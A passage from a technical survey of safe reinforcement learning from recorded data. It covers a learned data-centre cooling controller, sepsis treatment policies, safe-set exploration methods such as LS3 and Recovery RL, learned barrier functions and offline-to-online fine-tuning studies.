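where f is a fan's speed, o is how far a valve is open, T_c is a temperature in the cold aisle from which the servers draw air, and T_l is the temperature of the air leaving a unit. The limits ρ_c and ρ_l are the highest acceptable values of those temperatures. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 10 percent saves about 27 percent of its power. The logarithm makes the penalty for heat rise smoothly. It is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 3 at three degrees above it.

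Safety is thus a penalty inside the reward, with no separate safety constraint. The engineers chose the penalty's weight by scaling every reward term to a similar average size. In a small test room, multiplying the weight of the cold-aisle penalty by 5 or 10 changed energy use little, and the temperature stayed below the limit each time.

To make up for the narrow data, Zhan and colleagues built some knowledge of the room into the model that predicts its temperatures:

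- **Layout.** The network is a graph that links each sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. The model therefore does not have to discover from the data which units cool which aisle.
- **Symmetry in time.** One part of the model predicts how the state will change over the next step, and another part starts from the resulting state and predicts the change backwards. Training penalises any mismatch. If the forward part predicts a rise of 0.2, the backward part should predict a fall of 0.2. (The model applies this to its internal summary of the state, not directly to temperatures.)

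The researchers then trained the policy much as in TD3+BC, but added a penalty for actions on which the forward and backward predictions disagree. Disagreement suggests that the model cannot reliably predict the action's effects. Removing the layout or the symmetry made the temperature predictions less accurate, and removing the symmetry also reduced the energy savings in the test room.

### Taking over four units, then all of them

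Before letting a policy run the cooling, Zhan and colleagues ran off-policy evaluations and inspected the commands it would have issued. Once it was running, they averaged each command with the previous four, so that a single odd output could not suddenly change a fan's speed. The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four units per room, while the conventional controllers ran the rest. After those tests went well, the policy took over six units and then all of them.

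The stages matter because each one changes the conditions in which the policy acts. In the logs, every unit had a conventional controller. While most units still have one, those controllers can partly compensate for the learned policy's mistakes. When the policy controls the whole room, nothing else responds to a rise in temperature, and the logs contain no example of a room run this way.

The table shows the energy used by the cooling units for every 100 units of energy used by the servers.

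| | Conventional controllers | Learned policy, four units | Learned policy, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.3–4.4 | 3.6–3.7 | 3.4 |
| Room B | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

This is the source of the paper's claim of 14 to 21 percent energy savings, which covers only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the plant that chills their water. In Room B, the largest saving is about 1 percent of the electricity used by the servers and cooling units together. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could have moved some of the work to the chilling plant. The researchers checked this twice and saw no clear change in the water temperature or the pumps, but they did not report the plant's total energy use.

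The largest savings also come from comparing autumn days under the learned policy with May days under the conventional controllers. A fairer test took place in Room B in the summer of 2024, when the learned policy ran four units for 14 days and the conventional controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Both kept the cold aisles below the 25°C limit, and the policy held the hot aisle more steadily at around 30°C.

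The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without breaking a safety or operating limit. The developers took these measurements themselves, and some of the authors worked for Global Data Solutions, which supported the experiments and helped fund the work. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the savings but does not test them. It also notes that an earlier claim of a 40 percent reduction at Google drew criticism because nobody could reproduce it, and that a conventional planning method later cut cooling costs at Google by a well-documented 17.9 percent.

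The operator would not risk trying less proven algorithms on the website's servers, so Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They trained several algorithms on 61 days of its logs and let each control the room for six hours at three levels of load, with a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. Their own method never exceeded the limit. Conservative Q-learning saved energy but let the cold aisle get too hot, despite its pessimistic value estimates.

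Other engineers avoid such trials for as long as they can. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy in a simulator because learning online might overheat the servers. Zhan and colleagues reject this approach because they consider accurate simulators of server rooms too hard to build.

Members of the same group had earlier combined the two ideas in a system for coal-fired power plants. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) learned a simulator of the combustion process from a plant's logs and used it to train a policy offline, subject to constraints. They report that the system improved combustion efficiency in four large plants in China, though this result again comes from the system's developers.

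### What records can settle and what needs a trial

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly, even though it had hardly been tried on them. A doctor can recognise this mistake by reading the policy's recommendations for patients in the records, before anyone uses the policy.

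Records can also be used to evaluate small changes to current practice. Suppose a new policy copies the doctors' mixture of choices at nine of ten steps, and at the other step always takes an action that they choose half the time. The nine copied steps each have a weight of 1. At the changed step, about 10,000 of the 20,000 records match the new policy, and each of these counts with a weight of 2. This is why Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to what doctors already do and that offer several options instead of one. The estimate still assumes that no hidden confounder influenced the choice at the changed step.

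A trial can remove the need for that assumption by assigning the new treatment at random, so that doctors' private impressions cannot affect which patients receive it. Showing the advice to every doctor and comparing the patients whose doctors followed it with the rest is not enough, because doctors would probably follow it more often for some kinds of patient than for others.

The main obstacle to testing a sepsis policy in a trial is the time and number of patients needed. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 5,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 18 to 16 percent. Some patients might die because of the policy before anyone could tell that it was worse. In a server room, the sensors show within minutes whether the temperature is rising, and an engineer can switch a unit back to its old controller. Hidden confounding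 is probably also less of a problem there, since the old controllers acted on sensor readings rather than unrecorded impressions.

But even a successful trial can miss rare failures. If dangerous overheating happened at random once every 670 hours on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. The cooling trial alone therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 13 such events a year. The recorded temperatures stayed well below the limit, which is better evidence of safety than the absence of violations, but only for the weather, server loads and equipment faults that occurred during those hours.

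## Point robots and a cable: exploring only near past successes

The data centre's operator limited the risk of a trial by letting the learned policy run only a few cooling units at first. A robot that practises on its own needs some other limit on what it tries. Quessy and colleagues build the safe set from states that led to success in earlier runs, and let the robot explore only where it can still get back to one of those states.

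### Planning back to a recorded run

The idea comes from model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the system to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Short plans can lead to an infeasible state. For example, a car might drive too fast to stop before a wall just beyond the end of its plan.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, solve this problem with records of earlier runs. Their controller stores every state from every run that reached the goal, together with the cost of finishing from there, such as the number of steps left. It then chooses a plan of N steps that will

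minimise h(x₀, u₀) + … + h(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + J(x_N) subject to x_N ∈ S

where x is a state, u is an action and h is the cost of one step. S is the set of stored states, and J(x_N) is the lowest recorded cost of finishing from the last state in the plan. Every step also has to satisfy the safety constraints.

With this rule, the controller always has a valid plan. At the start of a run, it can copy the first N steps of an earlier run. After taking the first step of a plan, it can keep the rest and add the action that an earlier run took from the stored state where the plan ends, which leads to the next stored state. Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the cost never rises from one run to the next.

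In one test of the method, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The initial run took 39 steps. The first run after it took 21, and the fourth took 16. A separate solver confirmed that the 16-step run was a local optimum.

The proofs assume that the controller knows exactly how the system responds to each action, that every run starts from the same state, and that at least one run has already succeeded. The last condition is often easy to meet; for example, a race car can follow the track very slowly on its first run.

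In *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019), the same two researchers extended the safe set to linear systems with uncertainty. For these systems, the set can include all the points between stored safe states, because averaging the actions of two runs also averages their paths. Averaging fails when there is an obstacle between the runs, because if one passes it on the left and the other on the right, the average path goes through it.

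### LS3: the same rule with camera images

A robot with a camera usually has no exact model of its surroundings, and it almost never sees the same image twice. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, therefore replaced the stored states and the exact model with neural networks. Before the robot practises, the algorithm trains these networks on successful demonstrations, recorded violations and, in some tasks, random movements:

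1. **Encoder.** This network compresses each image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, into 32 numbers. The other networks work only with these.
2. **Dynamics model.** A group of networks predicts how the 32 numbers will change after an action.
3. **Goal classifier and value function.** Each step earns −1 until the robot reaches the goal. The classifier recognises the goal, and the value function estimates the return from each state, so that even a short plan can be judged by its progress.
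4. **Constraint classifier.** This network estimates the probability that a state violates a constraint.
5. **Safe-set classifier.** This network estimates whether a state belongs in the safe set.

The obvious way to train the safe-set classifier f is to label each state 1 if it comes from a successful run and 0 otherwise. But a failed run may pass through perfectly good states before something goes wrong. Wilcox and colleagues therefore use the target

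max(1(s is in a successful run), γ_S · f(s′))

where s′ is the next state. Suppose a failed run enters a state that the classifier rates at 1. With γ_S at 0.9, the state one step earlier gets a target of 0.9 and the one before that gets 0.81. Both count as safe if the threshold is 0.8.

To choose an action, the planner samples at least 1,000 sequences of three or five actions and simulates each one 20 times with the dynamics model. It heavily penalises any sequence that ends outside the safe set or includes a state with more than a 20 percent chance of violating a constraint. It then samples new sequences similar to the best tenth, and repeats this for five rounds. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

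The robot can leave the safe set as long as it has a plan to return within a few steps. Because it replans after every action, it may never go back. If it reaches the goal by a new route, the states along that route join the safe set, which grows outwards from the demonstrations.

This is a weaker safeguard than Rosolia and Borrelli's. If the planner finds no plan that ends in the safe set, it lowers the threshold by a fifth and tries again, from 0.8 to 0.64, then to 0.51 and so on. It does this because the robot has to do something and the classifier's estimates may be too low. But this loosens the requirement when the robot is far from familiar states, where the requirement is most important.

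### Three simulated tasks and a cable

In the simplest test, a point robot had to travel around a large obstacle. Wilcox and colleagues supplied 50 successful demonstrations and 50 recordings of collisions. LS3 reached the goal in 98.8 percent of its training episodes and violated the constraint in 0.5 percent. Without the safe set, these figures were 81.8 and 1.9 percent.

In the two harder tasks, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone, and a robot had to push three blocks forward without pushing any off the table. The comparison methods were:

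- **Cloning, then SAC.** The policy starts as a clone of the demonstrations and then learns online, with a penalty for violations.
- **The same with Recovery RL.** A second policy takes over when a violation seems likely.
- **AWAC.** This algorithm learns offline from all the recordings and then continues online, also with a penalty.

The table gives the percentage of training episodes that ended in success and the percentage with a violation, averaged over ten runs.

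| Method | Arm: success, violation | Pushing: success, violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then SAC | 50.2, 14.6 | 42.5, 3.3 |
| The same with Recovery RL | 47.3, 14.2 | 46.6, 5.4 |
| AWAC | 25.5, 39.8 | 0.6, 13.8 |
| LS3 without the safe set | 73.6, 24.7 | 36.6, 12.2 |
| LS3 | 87.0, 10.2 | 64.8, 10.7 |

The safe set more than halved the arm's violations and greatly increased the success rate in pushing. In the pushing task, LS3 learned faster than the cloned policy that went on to learn with SAC, but it violated the constraint about three times as often. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the less successful methods spent less time near the places where violations happen. This is probably part of the reason, but LS3 also had more violations per success, with about 17 per 100 successes compared with 8 for the cloned policy.

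AWAC comes closest to plain offline learning followed by online practice, and it almost never completed the pushing task. Wilcox and colleagues suspect that long tasks with camera images are too hard for it. (The next case examines online fine-tuning without a safe set on more standard tasks.)

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, whose arms are delicate and rather imprecise. The robot held one end of a cable and had to guide it to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle, so the planner had to predict how the rest of the cable would bend. The recordings were 420 demonstrations that kept well clear of the obstacle and 150 runs that began like a demonstration and then switched to random movements.

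Over three training runs, LS3 soon completed the task faster than the demonstrations had. It also violated the constraint less often than the two methods that started from a clone, neither of which learned the task. However, the robot received images in which software had already separated the cable from the background, rather than raw camera images, and colour detection showed when the cable had reached the target or touched the obstacle.

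### Recovery RL: blocking actions that look dangerous

LS3 restricts the robot to places near its past successes. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, a group that overlaps heavily with the LS3 team, had earlier taken the opposite approach, in which the robot may try anything that does not look dangerous. Their algorithm trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation:

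Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. A task policy is trained to earn reward without regard to safety. If it proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, acts instead.

The task policy then learns as if its proposal had caused the result. Suppose it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away. The task policy learns that driving at the wall moves the robot backwards, so it stops proposing it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

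The two designs differ most in unfamiliar situations. LS3 normally avoids them unless it can plan a way back, whereas Recovery RL allows them unless its safety critic rates them as risky. Recovery RL therefore depends on recordings of many different kinds of violation. It does not need successful demonstrations, although its experiments included some for tasks where exploration was difficult.

In a task where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others, Recovery RL did much worse if it had not learned from recorded violations before practising. The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

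Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a physical robot. The score does not limit the number of violations, since 99 successes with 9 violations score the same as 999 successes with 99.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor at that point, which would work only if the person had time to react.

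### When failures shrink the safe set

Quessy and colleagues tested how many demonstrations a method like LS3 needs. They used three simulated robots that navigate from camera images:

- **Point robot.** It controls its velocity and has to go around a block.
- **Bottleneck robot.** It also controls its velocity, and has to pass through a narrow pipe between two chambers without touching the walls.
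- **Acceleration-controlled robot.** It has to go around a block too, but it controls only its acceleration, and a single image does not show how fast it is moving.

With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the point robot never learned to reach the goal. The bottleneck robot failed with fewer than 50, and the acceleration-controlled robot did not learn reliably with any number tried. These thresholds probably depend on the implementation as well as the task, since Wilcox and colleagues had succeeded on a very similar point task with 50 successful demonstrations and 50 collisions.

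The robots failed because states can drop out of the safe set during practice. Suppose 50 successful demonstrations pass through a state near the start, so the classifier rates it at almost 1. An imperfect policy then starts from there and fails 13 times. If we ignore the partial credit that failed runs can receive, the estimate falls to 50/63, or about 0.79, just below a threshold of 0.8. With 125 demonstrations, it would take 32 failures to have the same effect.

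Once states near the start drop out of the safe set, the planner has fewer acceptable plans, so the robot explores less and is more likely to fail again. The value function also becomes more pessimistic. After 50 rounds of online training, the point robot's safe set had practically disappeared, and the robot stayed where it started, unlikely to hit anything but useless.

### Forgetting failures to keep exploring

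Quessy and colleagues call their solution "optimistic forgetting". If the average return over the last 25 episodes, scaled from 0 to 1, is below 0.5, the algorithm deletes those episodes from the training data. The original demonstrations remain, so the safe set does not shrink every time the robot performs poorly. With this change, the point robot could learn from as few as 25 demonstrations, and the acceleration-controlled robot learned to reach its goal with 125.

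However, the deleted episodes may contain the only evidence of a danger. Suppose a shortcut works 40 percent of the time and otherwise ends in a collision. In one group of 25 episodes, the robot succeeds 10 times. If a success counts as 1 and a collision as 0, the average is 0.4 and the algorithm deletes the whole group. In a later group of 25, the robot succeeds 15 times by luck, and the algorithm keeps the whole group. In the remaining data, the shortcut appears to work 60 percent of the time.

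The constraint classifier learns from the same data. It keeps the collisions in the original recordings, so it should still recognise familiar obstacles. But it loses the collisions from practice, including any that the original recordings did not cover. The networks will have learned something from these episodes before the deletion, but further training can erase it.

A more cautious version could leave failed episodes out only when training the safe set and the value function, and keep them for the dynamics model and the constraint classifier. Quessy and colleagues do not test this. They write that forgetting also improves the dynamics model and the constraint classifier, which could be true if it gets a stuck robot moving again and produces more varied data. But they report returns and maps of the learned functions, not violation rates, so their results do not show whether forgetting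 failures led to more collisions.

### Generating the recordings automatically

To produce recordings without hand-written controllers, Quessy and colleagues used an exploration algorithm called state marginal matching. The agent learns several "skills", each identified by a number z, and receives the reward

log p*(s) − log ρ_z(s) + log p(z | s) − log p(z)

Here ρ_z(s) is how often skill z visits state s, so the second term rewards states that the skill rarely visits. The third term rewards states from which a network can predict the skill in use, which encourages the skills to differ. The last term is constant if all skills are equally likely.

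The first term contains the hand-made guidance. The designer chooses p*, the distribution of states the agent should visit, and Quessy and colleagues based it on the distance to the goal. As printed, their formula increases with distance, but the rest of the paper makes clear that they meant to reward being close. A related algorithm without such a target produced varied skills, but none that reached the goal.

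Distance alone was not enough either. The agent got stuck against the block because going around it meant first moving away from the goal. The researchers therefore added a penalty for violations and a bonus for reaching the goal. Together, the three terms form a shaped reward, which demonstrations were supposed to replace. Someone still has to design this reward for each task, but its flaws do less harm than in ordinary shaping because the agent only has to produce useful recordings, and the final controller still learns from the sparse reward.

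The agent explored for 4 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 episodes of 100 steps. It could hit the block throughout, which is practical only in a simulator. Quessy and colleagues then selected 100 recordings that reached the goal and 100 that violated the constraint. They ran this test only on the point robot, with its position given directly instead of as an image. The method did not find useful behaviour for the acceleration-controlled robot in a reasonable time.

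A robot trained on these recordings took longer to learn than one trained on recordings from hand-written controllers, partly because the exploring agent never learned to stop at the goal. But after 50 online episodes, the first robot had the larger safe set. Quessy and colleagues conclude that more varied data lead to safer exploration. This is plausible, since the robot has seen more ways to fail, but a larger safe set makes exploration safer only if the added states are actually safe.

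### Barrier functions learned offline

A safe set built from past successes combines safety with ability. It leaves out states that are harmless but from which the robot has never reached the goal. A control barrier function describes safety alone. It assigns each state x a number B(x) that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative otherwise, and the controller may use only actions for which

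rate of change of B + κ(B) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Suppose a car can set its speed directly, B is its distance from a wall in metres, and κ(B) is 0.5B. At 10 metres, the car can approach at no more than 5 metres per second, and at 1 metre at no more than 0.5, so it never hits the wall.

A barrier can filter the output of any controller. At each step, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the controller's output. If that output is 8 metres per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at 20 metres from the wall but reduces it to 5 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall.

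Distance no longer works as a barrier if the car controls only its acceleration, because a fast car needs more room to brake. Finding a valid barrier by hand is difficult for most robots, so Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn one from recordings. Their method starts from a function ℓ(x), written by the designer, which is negative in unsafe states. The barrier should then satisfy

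B(x) = min(ℓ(x), max B(x′))

where the maximum is over the available actions and x′ is the next state. This is the feasibility value from the driving case with its sign reversed, so B is negative if the robot can no longer avoid a violation. To avoid judging unrecorded actions, the method uses the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning, which gives more weight to the safest of the recorded next states.

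Unlike implicit Q-learning, V-OCBF has no separate critic to average over random outcomes, so a lucky gust that pushes a drone away from a wall can make the state look safer than it is. Tayal and colleagues argue that an expectile is less sensitive to lucky outcomes than a true maximum, but the problem remains when outcomes are random.

They tested the filter on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. A cloned policy was safe in 48.9 percent of episodes without the filter and 98.3 percent with it. FISOR, the best of the offline methods without a filter, reached 95.8 percent. The filter needs a model of how actions change the state, and replacing the learned model with the true one raised the filtered policy's safety rate to 99.5 percent. On five speed-limit tasks for simulated robots, V-OCBF had the lowest violation rates of the methods compared.

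In theory, an exact barrier with an exact model keeps the vehicle safe at every step. The learned version failed in about 1 episode in 58, and Tayal and colleagues state that it is not a formally verified certificate. They tested it on a fixed policy, not on one that was still learning. A policy that explores would probably take the vehicle into states where the recordings provide less information about the barrier.

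### Where the recorded violations come from

LS3 and Recovery RL both need recorded violations. V-OCBF needs recorded unsafe states too, since otherwise ℓ is never negative in the data.

In simulation, the researchers used simple scripts to produce violations, either placing a point robot at random and steering it into an obstacle or adding noise to an arm's movements near a stack of blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a few violations under human supervision can prevent many uncontrolled ones later, and this is worthwhile when a violation means a toppled block.

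With a more fragile robot, such as a drone, an engineer could stage some of the data. LS3's constraint classifier classifies one state at a time, so a person might be able to hold the drone against an obstacle with its motors off and record the images. Recovery RL's safety critic and the barrier function also have to learn which movements lead to a violation, which still images do not show. Slow collisions with a soft net would show some of this, but not how much room the drone needs to stop at full speed.

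## Sixty-three tests of starting online learning from an offline policy

LS3 needs a safe set, a model of the robot and recorded violations. A simpler approach is to fine-tune an offline policy online without restricting its actions. In many experiments, this fine-tuning makes the policy worse at first, although one would expect a policy already trained on task data to need less online training than an untrained one and to fail less often during it.

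### Why performance drops

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) compared four offline methods on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object. The methods used camera images and a reward given only for success. All four scored about 0.5 after offline training. Implicit Q-learning, TD3+BC and AWAC then improved only slowly online. Conservative Q-learning lost its offline performance soon after online training began, and needed a lot of practice to recover before improving further.

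The drop comes from the pessimism that protects the policy during offline training. Suppose the policy has learned a grasp that is truly worth 0.8, but the pessimistic critic values it at 0.1. This does no harm offline, because the critic values every other action even lower. Once online learning begins, the arm tries a nudge, and the critic learns that it is worth 0.3. The nudge now looks better than the grasp, so the policy switches to it and its performance falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The policy recovers only after new successful grasps have raised the critic's estimate for grasping.

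The Q-values in the experiment fit this explanation. They were far too low after offline training and jumped when practice began, and the policy recovered as they reached the right range. Nakamoto and colleagues also note that in earlier papers, policies from the more effective offline methods often improved less online, even on the same task.

### Calibrated values, mixed data and a guide

Nakamoto and colleagues keep the pessimism but limit how low it can push the estimates. Conservative Q-learning penalises high Q-values for the policy's actions. Their method, Cal-QL, replaces Q(s, a) in that part of the penalty with

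max(Q(s, a), V_b(s))

where V_b(s) is the value of the behaviour policy in state s. They estimate it by adding up the rewards that the recordings earned from that state onwards. Once Q(s, a) falls below V_b(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty. If the recorded behaviour is worth 0.5 in the example, the estimate for the grasp stays at about 0.5 or above, and the nudge at 0.3 cannot displace it. An action worth 0.6 still could, so a smaller drop remains possible. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

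Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, skip offline training altogether. Their method, RLPD, starts with untrained networks and learns online, but takes half of every training batch from the old recordings and half from new experience. Simply adding old data to a standard online algorithm worked poorly, partly because the critic's estimates could grow without limit, as in the earlier example of the lunging robot. Ball and colleagues therefore use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers that enter the critic's last layer. The estimates then satisfy

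|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the size of the last layer's weights. This prevents runaway estimates without discouraging the agent from trying unfamiliar actions. RLPD also trains many critics and updates them several times per step, so that it learns more from each attempt. Its results were up to 2.5 times as good as those of earlier methods. The drawback is that an untrained policy does the first part of the practising.

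*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts each episode with the old policy. This guide policy acts for a set number of steps, then a second policy takes over and learns to finish the task. As the second policy improves, the guide acts for fewer steps.

Suppose a task requires an agent to choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a guide makes the first 19 choices correctly, the agent succeeds half of the time and soon learns the last choice. The guide can then make only the first 18 choices, then 17, and so on until the agent makes all 20 itself.

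The paper proves more generally that, with a suitable guide, the amount of experience needed grows only polynomially, even if the agent explores just by taking occasional random actions. The guide must reach the kinds of states that the best policy visits, but it need not take the best actions there. This condition is weaker than a finite coverage coefficient, which requires the data to contain the best policy's actions as well as its states. The agent can make up for missing actions by trying them itself during practice.

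Moving the handover suddenly changes the states the learner starts from. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this shift can make an algorithm such as PPO, which learns only from recent experience, unlearn its policy. Implicit Q-learning, which *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* used, is less affected because it also learns from stored data.

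### When to trust the policy and when to trust the data

These methods differ in what they keep, and their ranking changes from task to task. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method that kept the pretrained agent and discarded the old data clearly beat RLPD in a large D4RL maze, but RLPD won by a wide margin when a simulated hand had to move a ball.

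They explain the difference by comparing the average return of the recordings with that of the pretrained policy. In the maze, about 10 percent of the recorded runs reached the goal, while a policy pretrained with Cal-QL did so about 25 percent of the time. In the hand task, all 36 demonstrations succeeded, but the pretrained policy succeeded only 1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning should preserve whichever has the higher average return, the recorded behavior or the pretrained policy.

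Li, Ni and colleagues tested this rule on 63 combinations of dataset and pretraining method. They pretrained three policies on each of 21 D4RL datasets, one each with Cal-QL, ReBRAC (a refinement of TD3+BC) and cloning. They treated a pretrained policy and its dataset as equal unless their returns clearly differed by more than 0.05, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

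Each policy then trained online for 500,000 steps under several designs, with ten runs per design. Two designs preserve the pretrained policy, one by collecting 5,000 steps of experience before making any updates and the other by keeping the penalties used in offline training. Two other designs preserve the data by drawing half of each batch from the old recordings. One of these starts with the pretrained networks, and the other resets the networks to random values. The researchers compared the better design from each pair.

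| Stronger starting point | Combinations | Prediction | Correct | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 32 | Preserving the policy works better | 24 | 2 |
| Neither | 8 | No clear difference | 2 | – |
| Dataset | 23 | Preserving the data works better | 19 | 1 |

Of the 63 predictions, 45 were correct and 3 were the opposite of what happened. In the other 15, the rule either predicted a difference when none appeared or predicted none when one did. Always predicting in favor of the policy would have been correct 27 times, so the rule is an improvement, though its accuracy depends somewhat on the chosen margin. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the number of correct predictions falls to 37.

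The type of task may also explain part of the result. Of the 32 combinations with a stronger policy, 27 involve simple running or hopping robots. Of the 23 with stronger data, 17 involve a robot hand or a simulated kitchen, where rewards are sparse and several of the datasets contain only successful demonstrations. These two kinds of task differ in many ways besides whether the policy or the data is stronger.

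Li, Ni and colleagues also examined how the critic changes when a method stops using the old data. In an example with strong data and a weak policy, the critic's error on the old data rose above 1,000 and its estimates diverged. With a strong policy, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. A strong policy probably needs the old data less because its own attempts already include successful behaviour.

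Applying the rule requires the pretrained policy's true return, which an engineer normally measures by running the policy. Li, Ni and colleagues tried using the critic's estimates instead, but only 51 percent of the predictions were then correct, and 30 percent were the opposite of what happened. On a real robot, choosing how to start online learning may therefore require some runs without protection.

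### The dispute over the critic

Three papers from 2026 examine whether to carry over the pretrained policy, its critic or both. All three mainly use the flow-based or diffusion policies described earlier.

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, July 2026) compared two agents that started with the same cloned policy. One agent's critic was pretrained on the old data, while the other's started with random values. Both agents then practised six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a block, fitting a tool onto a square peg and solving a button puzzle. The pretrained critic brought little or no benefit, and in several tasks it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared with practice. The result was similar with RLPD and with 20 updates per step instead of one.

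Dong and colleagues argue that the pretrained critic learns the wrong values because it estimates what an action is worth if the old policy continues afterwards, while fine-tuning needs the value under a better policy. In the earlier maze example, the value of the junction doubled once the robot had learned to turn correctly. They tried three ways of improving the policy offline so that the critic would learn better values, but none helped.

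The data may be part of the reason. Each task had only 10 to 100 demonstrations, and a policy cloned from them tends to repeat similar actions. A critic trained on such data can learn how good a state is but little about which action is better there. The same weakness limited offline learning on narrow human demonstrations, so the finding may not carry over to large, varied datasets.

The proposed remedy is to clone several policies from the same demonstrations, let each act, and give the critic all the results. On average, this performed 1.26 times as well as pretraining the critic. It requires 20 to 200 extra attempts per task, and 10 to 30 percent of these failed in the experiments.

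*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) proposed cloning a policy and adding a new critic just before online learning. The critic first trains on the offline data, usually for 10,000 steps instead of the million in conventional offline training. The policy also learns from the critic during this warm-up, so "critic-free" is a slight exaggeration. The researchers found that online learning could become unstable without the warm-up.

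They added this change to four algorithms and tested each on 25 OGBench tasks and three Robomimic tasks, which use human demonstrations. The table shows success rates, in percent, for one of the four, a version of Flow Q-Learning with action chunks, with each rate averaged over five tasks. Practice lasted a million steps.

| Tasks | Conventional: before practice | Conventional: after | Fresh critic: before practice | Fresh critic: after |
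|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 4.9 | 58.3 | 1.0 | 80.1 |
| Drawers, windows and buttons | 84.5 | 100 | 8.4 | 100 |

The fresh critic did much better with three cubes. In the second group of tasks, both versions ended with perfect scores, but the one with the fresh critic started from a much weaker policy, which scored 8 percent instead of 84. Only the final score may matter in a simulator, but on a real robot the weaker start would mean many more failed attempts.

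On the Robomimic tasks, the two approaches were roughly level. The fresh critic was worse in some cases. On one four-cube task, a different algorithm reached 72 percent with a fresh critic and 90 percent without one. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old critic does the most harm when its values suit the new policy poorly. They illustrate this in a small grid whose recordings mostly lead to a bad outcome. Because they built the mismatch into the grid, the example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

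In October, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, studied practice after the old data are gone, for example because of privacy rules or storage limits. Many offline methods contain a behaviour model that clones the recorded actions, and a critic that chooses among its proposals or guides a second policy. If cloning continues after the old data have gone, the model starts to copy the agent's own recent attempts, with the following results:

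1. The model forgets recorded actions that the agent has not repeated recently.
2. It proposes a narrower range of actions, so the agent explores less.
3. The critic sees little variety and loses its ability to tell good states from bad ones.
4. The agent repeats the same failures, and the model copies those too.

Islam and colleagues stop the cloning and freeze the behaviour model, while the pretrained critic keeps learning. They tested this with three algorithms on 35 OGBench tasks. With Flow Q-Learning, success on the two-cube tasks was 0 percent if cloning continued and 98 percent if it stopped. When a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball to a target, success was 0 percent with continued cloning and 30 percent without it. Making the cloning term ten times weaker did not prevent the collapse in success. Collecting 25,000 steps with the pretrained policy before practice prevented it,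 but freezing the model still gave better results.

Freezing the behaviour model worked only if it could represent several ways of acting. With a simple policy that centres on one action, performance collapsed whether or not cloning continued. If the frozen model never proposes the right action, a critic that only chooses among its proposals cannot select that action, however accurate its values are.

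| Study | Policy or behaviour model | Critic | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, July | Kept | Random start was as good as pretraining | Kept |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, August | Kept | Fresh, with a short warm-up on old data | Kept |
| Islam and colleagues, October | Behaviour model kept and frozen | Pretrained, then updated | Discarded |

All three carry over the learned policy and let the critic learn from new experience. The October result doesn't contradict the others, because Islam and colleagues did not compare their pretrained critic with a new one. In the July and August experiments, a new critic could still learn from the old recordings. Without them, it would have to learn everything from the agent's own attempts, and a pretrained critic might be more useful.

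These findings also fit the rule about preserving the stronger starting point. The Robomimic demonstrations all succeed, while the policies cloned from them often fail, so under this rule the data should be kept. Dong and colleagues keep it by drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations.

### What practice costs and what it can gain

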